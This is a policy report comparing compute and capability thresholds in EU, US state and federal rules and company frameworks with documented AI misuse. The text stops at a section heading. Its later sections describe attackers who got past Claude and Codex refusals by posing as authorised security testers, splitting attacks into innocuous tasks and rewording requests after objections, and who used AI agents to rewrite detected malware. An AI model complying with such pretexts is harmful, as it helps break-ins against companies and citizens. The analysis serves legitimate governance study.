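# Do Frontier AI Thresholds Miss Misuse of Cheap, Older and Smaller Models?

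## What is a frontier threshold, and what is a commodity model?

A frontier threshold is a line, in a law or in an AI company's own safety policy, that separates the most capable AI models from the rest. Developers of models above the line have extra duties, typically to test for dangerous abilities, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Most of these duties don't apply to models below the line. Governments began setting these thresholds in 2023 with extreme cases in mind, such as a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon or makes a powerful cyberattack much easier.

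People also misuse AI in more ordinary ways, such as writing scam messages, cloning voices and making sexual images of real people without their consent. A commodity model may be good enough for these uses. Commodity models are behind the frontier and widely available at low cost because they are small, old, openly released or cheaply hosted. If offenders mostly use commodity models, the strictest rules cover models they mostly don't use. We need evidence to know whether this is the case, and interpreting it requires being clear about what the thresholds measure and what "commodity" means.

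### Training compute

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, a computer runs text through the model, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication.

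Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not the speed at which they are performed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 A100s at that speed, and more in practice, because chips in real training runs fall well short of their rated speed. The worked examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use about half the rated speed.

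For most large language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing the token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Developers can instead calculate compute from hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts either method and tolerates an error of 30 percent.

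Two models from Meta's Llama 3 family show the range. The small one has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained the family on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The large one has 405 billion parameters and saw 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The second result matches the figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own paper on the family.

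The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The usual American threshold is 10^26, which first appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked. The small Llama used about a fourteenth of the European threshold and less than a hundredth of the American one. The large Llama used almost four times the European threshold but only 38 percent of the American one.

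The formula needs one adjustment for many newer models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so most of the parameters are not used for that token. Compute estimates conventionally count only the active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026) does for open models. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Kimi K2 has more than twice the parameters of the large Llama but took less than a tenth of the compute to train.

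The formula also leaves out several things that can make cheap models more capable. According to Heim and Koessler, improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples), can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning usually uses around 1 percent of the original run's compute. A user can also spend more compute when running the model, for instance by sampling many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds no compute rule that attaches any duty to this. It suggests, though it has not measured this, that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might take only 10^24 in a design that relies on repeated sampling. A developer can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs to pass on some of its ability. Under the Commission's guidelines,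 the developer need not count the compute that went into the larger model.

### Why regulators count operations

A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, while a capability threshold is based on what the model can do. Evaluators test for a dangerous ability, and if the model reaches a set level, the developer must put stronger safeguards in place. The safety policies of the leading companies mostly use capability thresholds, which measure the danger more directly. For example, testing whether a model can coach a novice through making a pathogen is a far more direct measure of biological weapons risk than the amount of computation used to train it.

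*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives several reasons a legislator might hesitate to rely on tests of a model's abilities alone. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift scores. Evaluators have no standard set of tests, so two competent teams may disagree about the same model. A developer could train a model to do badly on the tests that trigger regulation. A model's failure to show an ability is weak evidence that it lacks the ability, since better prompting or added tools may bring it out later. A thorough test also needs a finished model, so it can happen only after the developer has spent the money to build one.

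Compute avoids these problems or has them in milder form. Developers have to plan a training run months ahead and can estimate its total compute before they start. Under EU law, a developer that expects to cross 10^25 must notify the Commission within two weeks. Using more compute also costs more money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has put the cost of developing GPT-4 at "much more" than $100 million, and an organisation that can pay that can also afford a compliance team. Universities and small firms stay below the threshold without having to do anything. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats this kind of exemption as a common purpose of thresholds across many fields of regulation. But a threshold that exempts everyone who trains cheaply will also exempt most models that are cheap to train, however people use them.

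Heim and Koessler argue that outsiders can verify compute, since cloud companies already know how many chip-hours each customer used. This advantage is less certain than the others claimed for compute thresholds, because no rule yet uses such verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that regulators still rely on developers' self-reported figures. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve as a first filter, with capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. Like other defenders of compute thresholds, they do not treat compute as a measure of danger.

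### Four properties of a commodity model

The word "commodity" combines four separate properties. A model is small if it has few parameters, old if newer models have surpassed it, cheap if it costs little to use, and open-weight if anyone can download its parameters, run it and modify it. A small, free model on a laptop may well have all four, but many models have only one or two.

A model's size is a poor guide to which side of a compute threshold it falls on. Kimi K2 is enormous but falls below 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters with 49 billion active, on more than 32 trillion tokens. That comes to about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP before any later training, which is too close to 10^25 for a rule-of-thumb estimate to show which side it is on. Moonshot AI's newer Kimi K3, described in Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class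 Model*, has 2.8 trillion parameters with 104 billion active. It would cross 10^25 after about 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than K2 received, so it is very probably over.

A model's age also doesn't determine whether it is above a compute threshold. GPT-4 was released in March 2023 and is far behind the best current models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still above the European threshold, while the much newer Kimi K2 is below it.

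| Model | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Training compute, FLOP | Against 10^25 | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion (all) | about 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | below | open-weight |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | below | open-weight |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | over 32 trillion | about 9.4 × 10^24 | too close to call | open-weight and hosted |
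| GPT-4 | undisclosed | undisclosed | about 2.1 × 10^25 | above | hosted |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion (all) | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | above | open-weight |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, can still be expensive to use. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) listed Kimi K3 at $15 per million output tokens and DeepSeek V4 at $0.87, a 17-fold difference between two open-weight models. Even if the download is free, users who run a model themselves must pay for hardware. At half a byte per parameter, K3 still takes up about 1.4 terabytes of memory and needs a rack of data-centre chips, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop.

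A hosted model is one that people can reach only through a provider's service. Because every request passes through the provider's computers, the provider can monitor use and ban users, however small or cheap the model is. For example, Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably fall below 10^25 FLOP, yet OpenAI kept them on its own servers. A provider may still choose not to monitor use, and below the threshold the law may not require it to. When people download an open-weight model, the developer can no longer monitor what they do with it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that people can run such a model without sending any prompts to the company that made it, which appeals both to hospitals with confidential records and to fraudsters. DeepSeek offers V4 both through its own paid service and as a download, so for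 any given crime it matters how the offender got access to the model as well as which model it was.

Safeguards are the measures a developer or host takes against harmful use: training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring and closing accounts. A downloaded copy of a model includes its refusal training but not the filters or account checks, which belong to the service around the model. An uncensored model is a model of any size that lacks refusal training, either because its maker left it out or because somebody removed it later.

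Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do harm over what they could do without it. It depends on the person as much as on the model. For example, a chatbot that writes fluent English greatly helps a scammer who speaks no English, but is of little use to a scammer who is a native speaker. So an offender's use of a model does not by itself establish uplift. A weak model that complies with a harmful request may also provide more uplift than a strong model that refuses.

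### Three ways a threshold can miss misuse

The simplest failure is a coverage gap, in which the offender uses a model that falls outside the threshold. The small Llama would be an example, as would many specialised models, which can be dangerous in one field on very little compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers repurposed to search for toxic molecules. It produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. ESM3, a model of proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, although *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it by a separate decision. Image generators fall outside too. None of the 33 publicly disclosed models of at least 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI identified in a mid-2025 search was an image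 generator. Lowering the threshold or designating particular models could in principle close a coverage gap.

Neither would help with a scope gap, where the rule covers the model but not the kind of harm. Suppose a fraudster writes romance-scam messages with a hosted model trained using far more than 10^26 operations. Its developer may have run every required test, on weapons and cyberattacks, without testing for this kind of fraud. The fraud probably falls outside the EU's definition of systemic risk too, since that definition is limited to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models, and models have been able to write such messages for years. Either the list of harms would have to be expanded, or another law would have to deal with the fraud.

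The last possibility is that the model is covered and the harm is on the list, but the developer loses control of the model because copies circulate after an open release or a theft. The developer has to act against misuse of the weights before then, because it cannot recall the copies afterward, as Meta cannot recall Llama 3.1 405B from the people who have downloaded it. People who modify their copies mostly fall outside the rules too. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU threshold. Fine-tuning with the usual 1 percent of the original compute would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

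## Which models and harms do current rules cover?

The European Union, California and New York pick out frontier models mainly by training compute. The White House and the AI companies rely more on tests of what a model can do. Most of these rules concern a few extreme harms: weapons that could kill many people, serious cyberattacks and models that escape human control. Some also list fraud, but with conditions that ordinary fraud doesn't meet.

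### The European Union

The EU AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it and makes it available in the EU. These duties begin well below 10^25 FLOP. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks. Because that definition is hard to apply, the European Commission's guidelines add a rule of thumb that a model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The small Llama, trained with 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, is well above this lower threshold.

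The provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. None of the four requires a provider to test whether its model helps people commit crimes, or to do anything about users who commit them.

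Such duties start at 10^25 FLOP, where the Act presumes systemic risk. The provider must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Open-source models are not exempt at this level. A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones.

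The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of models above that threshold. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, including the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can access it. A small but very popular model could therefore qualify in principle. Designation would still do little about everyday abuse, because the provider's extra duties would concern only systemic risks.

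A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. It names four systemic risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The last of these comes closest to ordinary misuse, but the code describes it as manipulation aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. A state-run influence campaign might fit that description, but a scam against one pensioner would not. Signatories must also look for other risks to public safety and fundamental rights, so a cautious provider could add fraud or sexual images to its list, though the code doesn't require it to.

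The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began, including GPT-4 and both Llamas, have until August 2027 to comply.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.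 Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Only large developers face the act's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes almost all the misuse this report covers. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. Theft here includes "theft by false pretense", a kind of fraud.

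Suppose a gang uses a covered model to cheat 10,000 people out of $20,000 each. The total loss is $200 million, a fifth of the required amount, spread over thousands of separate incidents. Gang members direct the work, so the model isn't acting without oversight. The case meets none of the three conditions, so it falls into the scope gap described earlier, even though the act covers the model and names a form of fraud.

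Oddly, the oversight condition also excludes a break-in in which a criminal directs a model through each step, because that is not a cyberattack "without meaningful human oversight". California's weapons clause doesn't mention cyber weapons. A break-in that a model carries out on its own could count if the damage were large enough.

New York's RAISE Act now follows much the same pattern. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader in that it also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the March 2026 amendments aligned its definitions with California's, including the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. The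 act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has no frontier AI law yet, but it has a bipartisan bill that would replace much of what the states have done. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first released a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. In July 2026 they and four colleagues introduced the narrower H.R. 9925. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 line and sorts developers into three tiers:

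| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | a public report on each new frontier model; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | a published risk framework; a yearly independent audit; registration |
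| Very large frontier developer | also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years | continuing assessment by a government-licensed verifier |

The middle tier is narrower than it looks, because a developer can cross 10^26 operations for much less than $1 billion. An Nvidia H100 chip running at about 40 percent of its rated speed performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. Most developers also spend heavily on staff and on experiments before the final run, but a lean company could train a frontier model without having to write a risk framework or hire an auditor.

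The bill's definition of catastrophic risk uses California's numbers, 50 people or $1 billion, but its weapons clause differs in two ways. It adds cyber weapons, so a model that helps a human hacker build one can count. It also requires that the model's assistance be "not publicly available". A separate exclusion covers information that anyone could find in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". So if a freely downloadable model already gives out some dangerous instructions, a frontier developer can't claim the exclusion on that basis alone. The developer might still argue that its help was publicly available in the ordinary sense, and the bill doesn't settle which reading applies.

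The bill is also ambiguous about fine-tuning. It counts the compute of the original training run together with any fine-tuning that a developer applies to an earlier model. Read literally, this could make a small firm a frontier developer if it fine-tunes someone else's 10^26 model. The EU avoids this by covering modifiers only if they use more than a third of the original compute. The bill leaves the definition of a substantial change to a frontier model to later regulations, which may or may not help the small firm.

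The bill lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official must review them at least every two years and consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". It is strange to require this while allowing only increases, because such advances let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower a compute threshold. An official who concluded that models trained with 10^25 operations had become dangerous would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, and nothing limits it to recommending increases.

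According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for frontier-AI risk disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. It targets the California and New York laws and a similar measure in Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect minors, so most state laws on sexual deepfakes and fraud should survive.

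The bill is not yet law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's introduction and referral to two House committees on July 23, with no later action. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to choose a score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The order has no compute threshold, and a model's size, age and training cost play no formal part. A small model that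 was unusually good at finding software flaws could therefore qualify.

The consequences of being covered are mild. A developer can choose to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify for being excellent at designing pathogens or at impersonating people's relatives on the phone.

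One short section of the order applies regardless of which model an offender uses, from a five-year-old open model to the newest hosted one. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. The section doesn't cover a romance scammer who never breaks into a computer, although wire fraud law still applies to him.

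Agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and the result seems narrower than the order. Companies reviewed it at the White House on August 4. According to Axios' *Scoop*, several people briefed on the meetings described a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework reportedly did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excluded open models and stated that nothing in it should restrict them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption the next day.

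If these reports are right, an open-weight model would go unreviewed even if it scored above the classified threshold. This exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds alone, since a check before release matters most for a model that nobody can recall afterward. But it would have less effect than it might seem to, because the strongest open-weight models mostly come from Chinese companies, which were never likely to join a voluntary American review. It matters more for American developers that might have taken part. Axios's sources also expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, which would exclude cheap closed models too.

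On September 9, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework in a letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Later that month, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* described the framework as final but still unpublished. The closed-only definition therefore comes from the accounts of people briefed in August. The White House's announcements in September and December were about company oversight and did not revise the definition.

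### The September accord

The first of those announcements was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The president and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed it on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight for frontier models: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The controls should monitor for cyber, biological and chemical risks and keep models from breaking into systems on their own. Mascellino does not list fraud, sexual images or harassment among the risks.

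The White House AI safety accord creates no legal duties, and its signatories had already adopted several of its recommendations, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). Deadlines were added in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

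The accord changes very little for commodity models. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI haven't signed it, and neither have the many small firms that modify or host other companies' models. An auditor might find weaknesses in how a signatory monitors user accounts, which would also help against misuse of its cheap hosted models, but the accord doesn't require that.

### The companies' own frameworks

A company's frontier safety framework applies to any of its models that reaches a capability threshold, however little compute it took to train. The framework can therefore cover small models that laws based on compute miss, but only for the capabilities the company has chosen to track.

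OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each has a "High" level, at which the company must have safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, at which it also needs them during development. The framework focuses on "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm would also be "net new", which excludes harms that people could already cause at the same scale and cost without frontier AI. This test weighs against including scams and harassment, which were common before frontier AI.

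An earlier version of OpenAI's framework also tracked persuasion. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and moved the issue to its usage policies and its rules for how models should behave. Its policies still forbade influence campaigns, but the framework no longer had a persuasion threshold that could delay a model's release.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, with separate levels for known and novel weapons, and for sabotage by the model itself and the automation of research. It had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, though Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills and monitors for their misuse. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. A model reaches the manipulation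 threshold if it can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and severe harm is likely to result. Like the European code, this threshold is closer to election interference than to romance scams.

Meta is an exception. Its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 listed large-scale fraud and scams among the catastrophic outcomes Meta would try to prevent, though only if they involved widespread economic damage. The framework shows that a company can write a capability threshold for fraud.

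The companies otherwise deal with ordinary crime through their usage policies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from using their models for fraud, harassment or sexual images of real people without consent. They also train models to refuse such requests, and they test for some of these abuses before release. The policies cover much more everyday misuse than the frameworks do, because they apply to a company's cheapest hosted model as well as its best. But the policies don't commit the company to a particular level of protection, and under the frameworks described here, a bad result on a romance-scam test would not block a release.

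Capability thresholds can also mean weaker safeguards for cheaper models. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under a set of protections it called ASL-3, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 under the lighter ASL-2. Haiku was less capable of helping with weapons, so the system worked as designed. Lighter safeguards for the less capable model make sense for biological misuse but would make less sense for fraud, where the cheaper model may write an equally good message.

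### Six models against the compute lines

The first version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator from 2022, probably falls below even the 10^23 FLOP line for the EU's lighter duties. Its makers reported about 150,000 hours of training on A100 chips. That would be 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP at the chips' full rated speed, or about 8 × 10^22 at half speed.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models in the world, is very probably above the European line and below the American line of 10^26. It would need about 160 trillion training tokens to pass the American line, roughly ten times as many as its predecessor received. Of the six models in the table, only xAI's Grok 4 is above the American line, and it is a hosted model.

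The table leaves out the White House framework, which reportedly excludes the four open-weight models. GPT-4 and Grok 4 were released long before the order, so a pre-release review could not have applied to them. A "yes" means only that the model is above the threshold. Whether its developer has duties today also depends on the law's dates and, under the American laws, on the developer's finances.

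| Model | Access | Training compute, FLOP | Above 10^23: EU lighter duties | Above 10^25: EU systemic risk | Above 10^26: California, New York, FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1 (images) | open-weight | about 8 × 10^22 (estimate) | probably not | no | no |
| Llama 3 8B | open-weight | 7.2 × 10^23 (estimate) | yes | no | no |
| GPT-4 | hosted | 2.1 × 10^25 (Epoch AI estimate) | yes | yes, on this estimate | no |
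| Llama 3.1 405B | open-weight | 3.8 × 10^25 (Meta's figure) | yes | yes | no |
| Kimi K3 | open-weight and hosted | probably between 10^25 and 10^26 (estimate) | yes | very probably | very probably not |
| Grok 4 | hosted | about 5 × 10^26 (Epoch AI estimate) | yes | yes | yes, on this estimate |

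## Which models appear in reported cyberattacks, fraud and influence campaigns?

Most offenders in public reports of AI misuse used hosted models from large American companies. Some posed as security testers to get past refusals, and some stole other people's access. Only a few cases clearly involve a frontier model, and only a few involve an open-weight model. In more than half of the cases, nobody has published which model version the offender used.

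The evidence comes mainly from AI companies, which describe accounts they have banned, and from security researchers, who analyze malware or find logs that attackers left behind. A company can detect misuse of its own service far better than misuse of a model running on someone's laptop, so these reports probably undercount misuse of open-weight models.

### Malware that calls a model

In July 2025, Ukrainian government offices received emails that appeared to come from ministry officials. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attached files contained malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team called LAMEHUG, and one version was disguised as an AI image generator. LAMEHUG sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model returned short Windows commands for collecting system information and documents. The malware ran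 the commands and sent the results to the attackers.

MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking techniques, links LAMEHUG to APT28, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. Google, which calls the same malware PROMPTSTEAL, observed APT28 using it in June 2025.

This is a clear coverage gap. Alibaba trained the underlying model on about 18 trillion tokens and the coding version on another 5.5 trillion, so the usual formula puts its training compute at about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the European threshold. The model was also about eight months old and well behind the best models. But a better model would probably have made little difference, because a competent programmer could have written the same commands into the malware. Fetching them from a model may mainly have made the malware harder for antivirus software to recognise.

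Nobody has published a count of LAMEHUG's victims. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that Google listed the malware as seen in real operations but didn't confirm that the commands worked reliably. The model is open-weight, but the attackers used a copy on Hugging Face, a site that distributes and runs open models, instead of running it themselves. A company could therefore still have cut off their access.

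PROMPTSPY, a piece of Android malware, uses a cheap hosted model in a similar way. The security company ESET discovered it, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's May *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how it works. The malware sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the smallest model in Google's Gemini 2.5 family, and the model replies with where to tap or swipe. Flash-Lite was far from the frontier by then, but this task doesn't need a frontier model. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTSPY but did not say how many victims there were.

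Two better-known examples were not real attacks, and counting them would double the number of malware cases without adding any victims. PromptLock, which made news in August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware, was a research prototype from New York University that used a small open-weight model from OpenAI. Google lists it as a proof of concept. HONESTCUE, which Google found in September 2025, asks Gemini to write part of its code while it runs. Google linked it to no known group and thought one person or a small team was still testing it.

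### Break-ins run through hosted models

The best-known case on the other side is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. They told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

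Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret. Anthropic named the tool but not the model version. Its main models were at or near the frontier at the time, so this is one of the few cases in which offenders probably used one of the best models available.

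A much less skilled attacker had similar tools a few months later. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* draws on more than 1,000 recorded sessions from a server that the attacker had broken into and used as a base. He worked mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and less with GPT-5.2-codex, OpenAI's coding model. His copy of Claude Code came from a software developer whose server had been compromised on February 2, 2026.

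The logs contain evidence of break-ins at 14 or more companies. The attacker often gave vague instructions and left Claude to find weaknesses, write the attack code and collect the data. He also had Claude estimate how much ransom the stolen data might bring. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the logs don't show that he made any money.

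Across all those sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex one. The attacker described everything as an authorised security test and reworded his requests when a model objected.

The attacker used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were at the frontier or had only just left it when he copied the developer's server on February 16. Opus 4.5 had come out in late November 2025 and GPT-5.2 in mid-December, and an evaluation of a model released in late January still used both as its frontier comparison. OALABS described them as at least one generation behind the frontier, but it was writing in June.

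A lower compute threshold would not have helped in this case. Models this capable are very probably above the European threshold already, and both companies test for hacking ability and monitor for its misuse. Their safeguards failed because the attacker's requests looked like a legitimate tester's.

OALABS thought the attacker could have done the same with a free model, and named Moonshot AI's Kimi as a likely substitute. Uren argued in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that Qwen 3.6 running on the attacker's own hardware would now be enough. Both are informed guesses, since neither OALABS nor Uren repeated the attacks with another model, but they suggest that the attacker's choice of Claude doesn't prove he needed it.

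### Anthropic's 2026 cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five hacking cases show the range of people involved:

- A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to the group known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It took over 300,000 national identity records from a North African agency and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. Its AI agents rewrote malware whenever security products detected it.
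- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for ransom, took more than a terabyte from one technology provider. Another affiliate broke into a software company and extracted data from about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.
- A Chinese-speaking group in Hunan, including two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations and stole student and citizen records. It also used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products around the clock.
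- A French-speaking hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 political and media targets, and built a search engine for looking up supporters of a political movement by name.
- A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking sites turned to AI companies, broke into one vendor's testing system and stole its keys for several AI services.

The offenders used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the small, medium and large models in Anthropic's main range. Anthropic doesn't break down the hacking cases by model, so it is unclear whether offenders used Haiku for any of the serious work. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. Across all types of misuse, the only case involving them was an attempt at illicit distillation.

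This could have several explanations other than offenders working behind the frontier. Anthropic credits the safeguards on Fable and Mythos, which greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful hacking tasks. Some offenders may not have had access to these models, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse. Opus 4.5 was also still a frontier model at the start of the period, so some of the earlier cases may have involved the best model available to the public.

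Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable and new, and warned that they aren't typical. They cover only a small part of the misuse it catches. In a separate analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

### Stolen, resold and uncensored models

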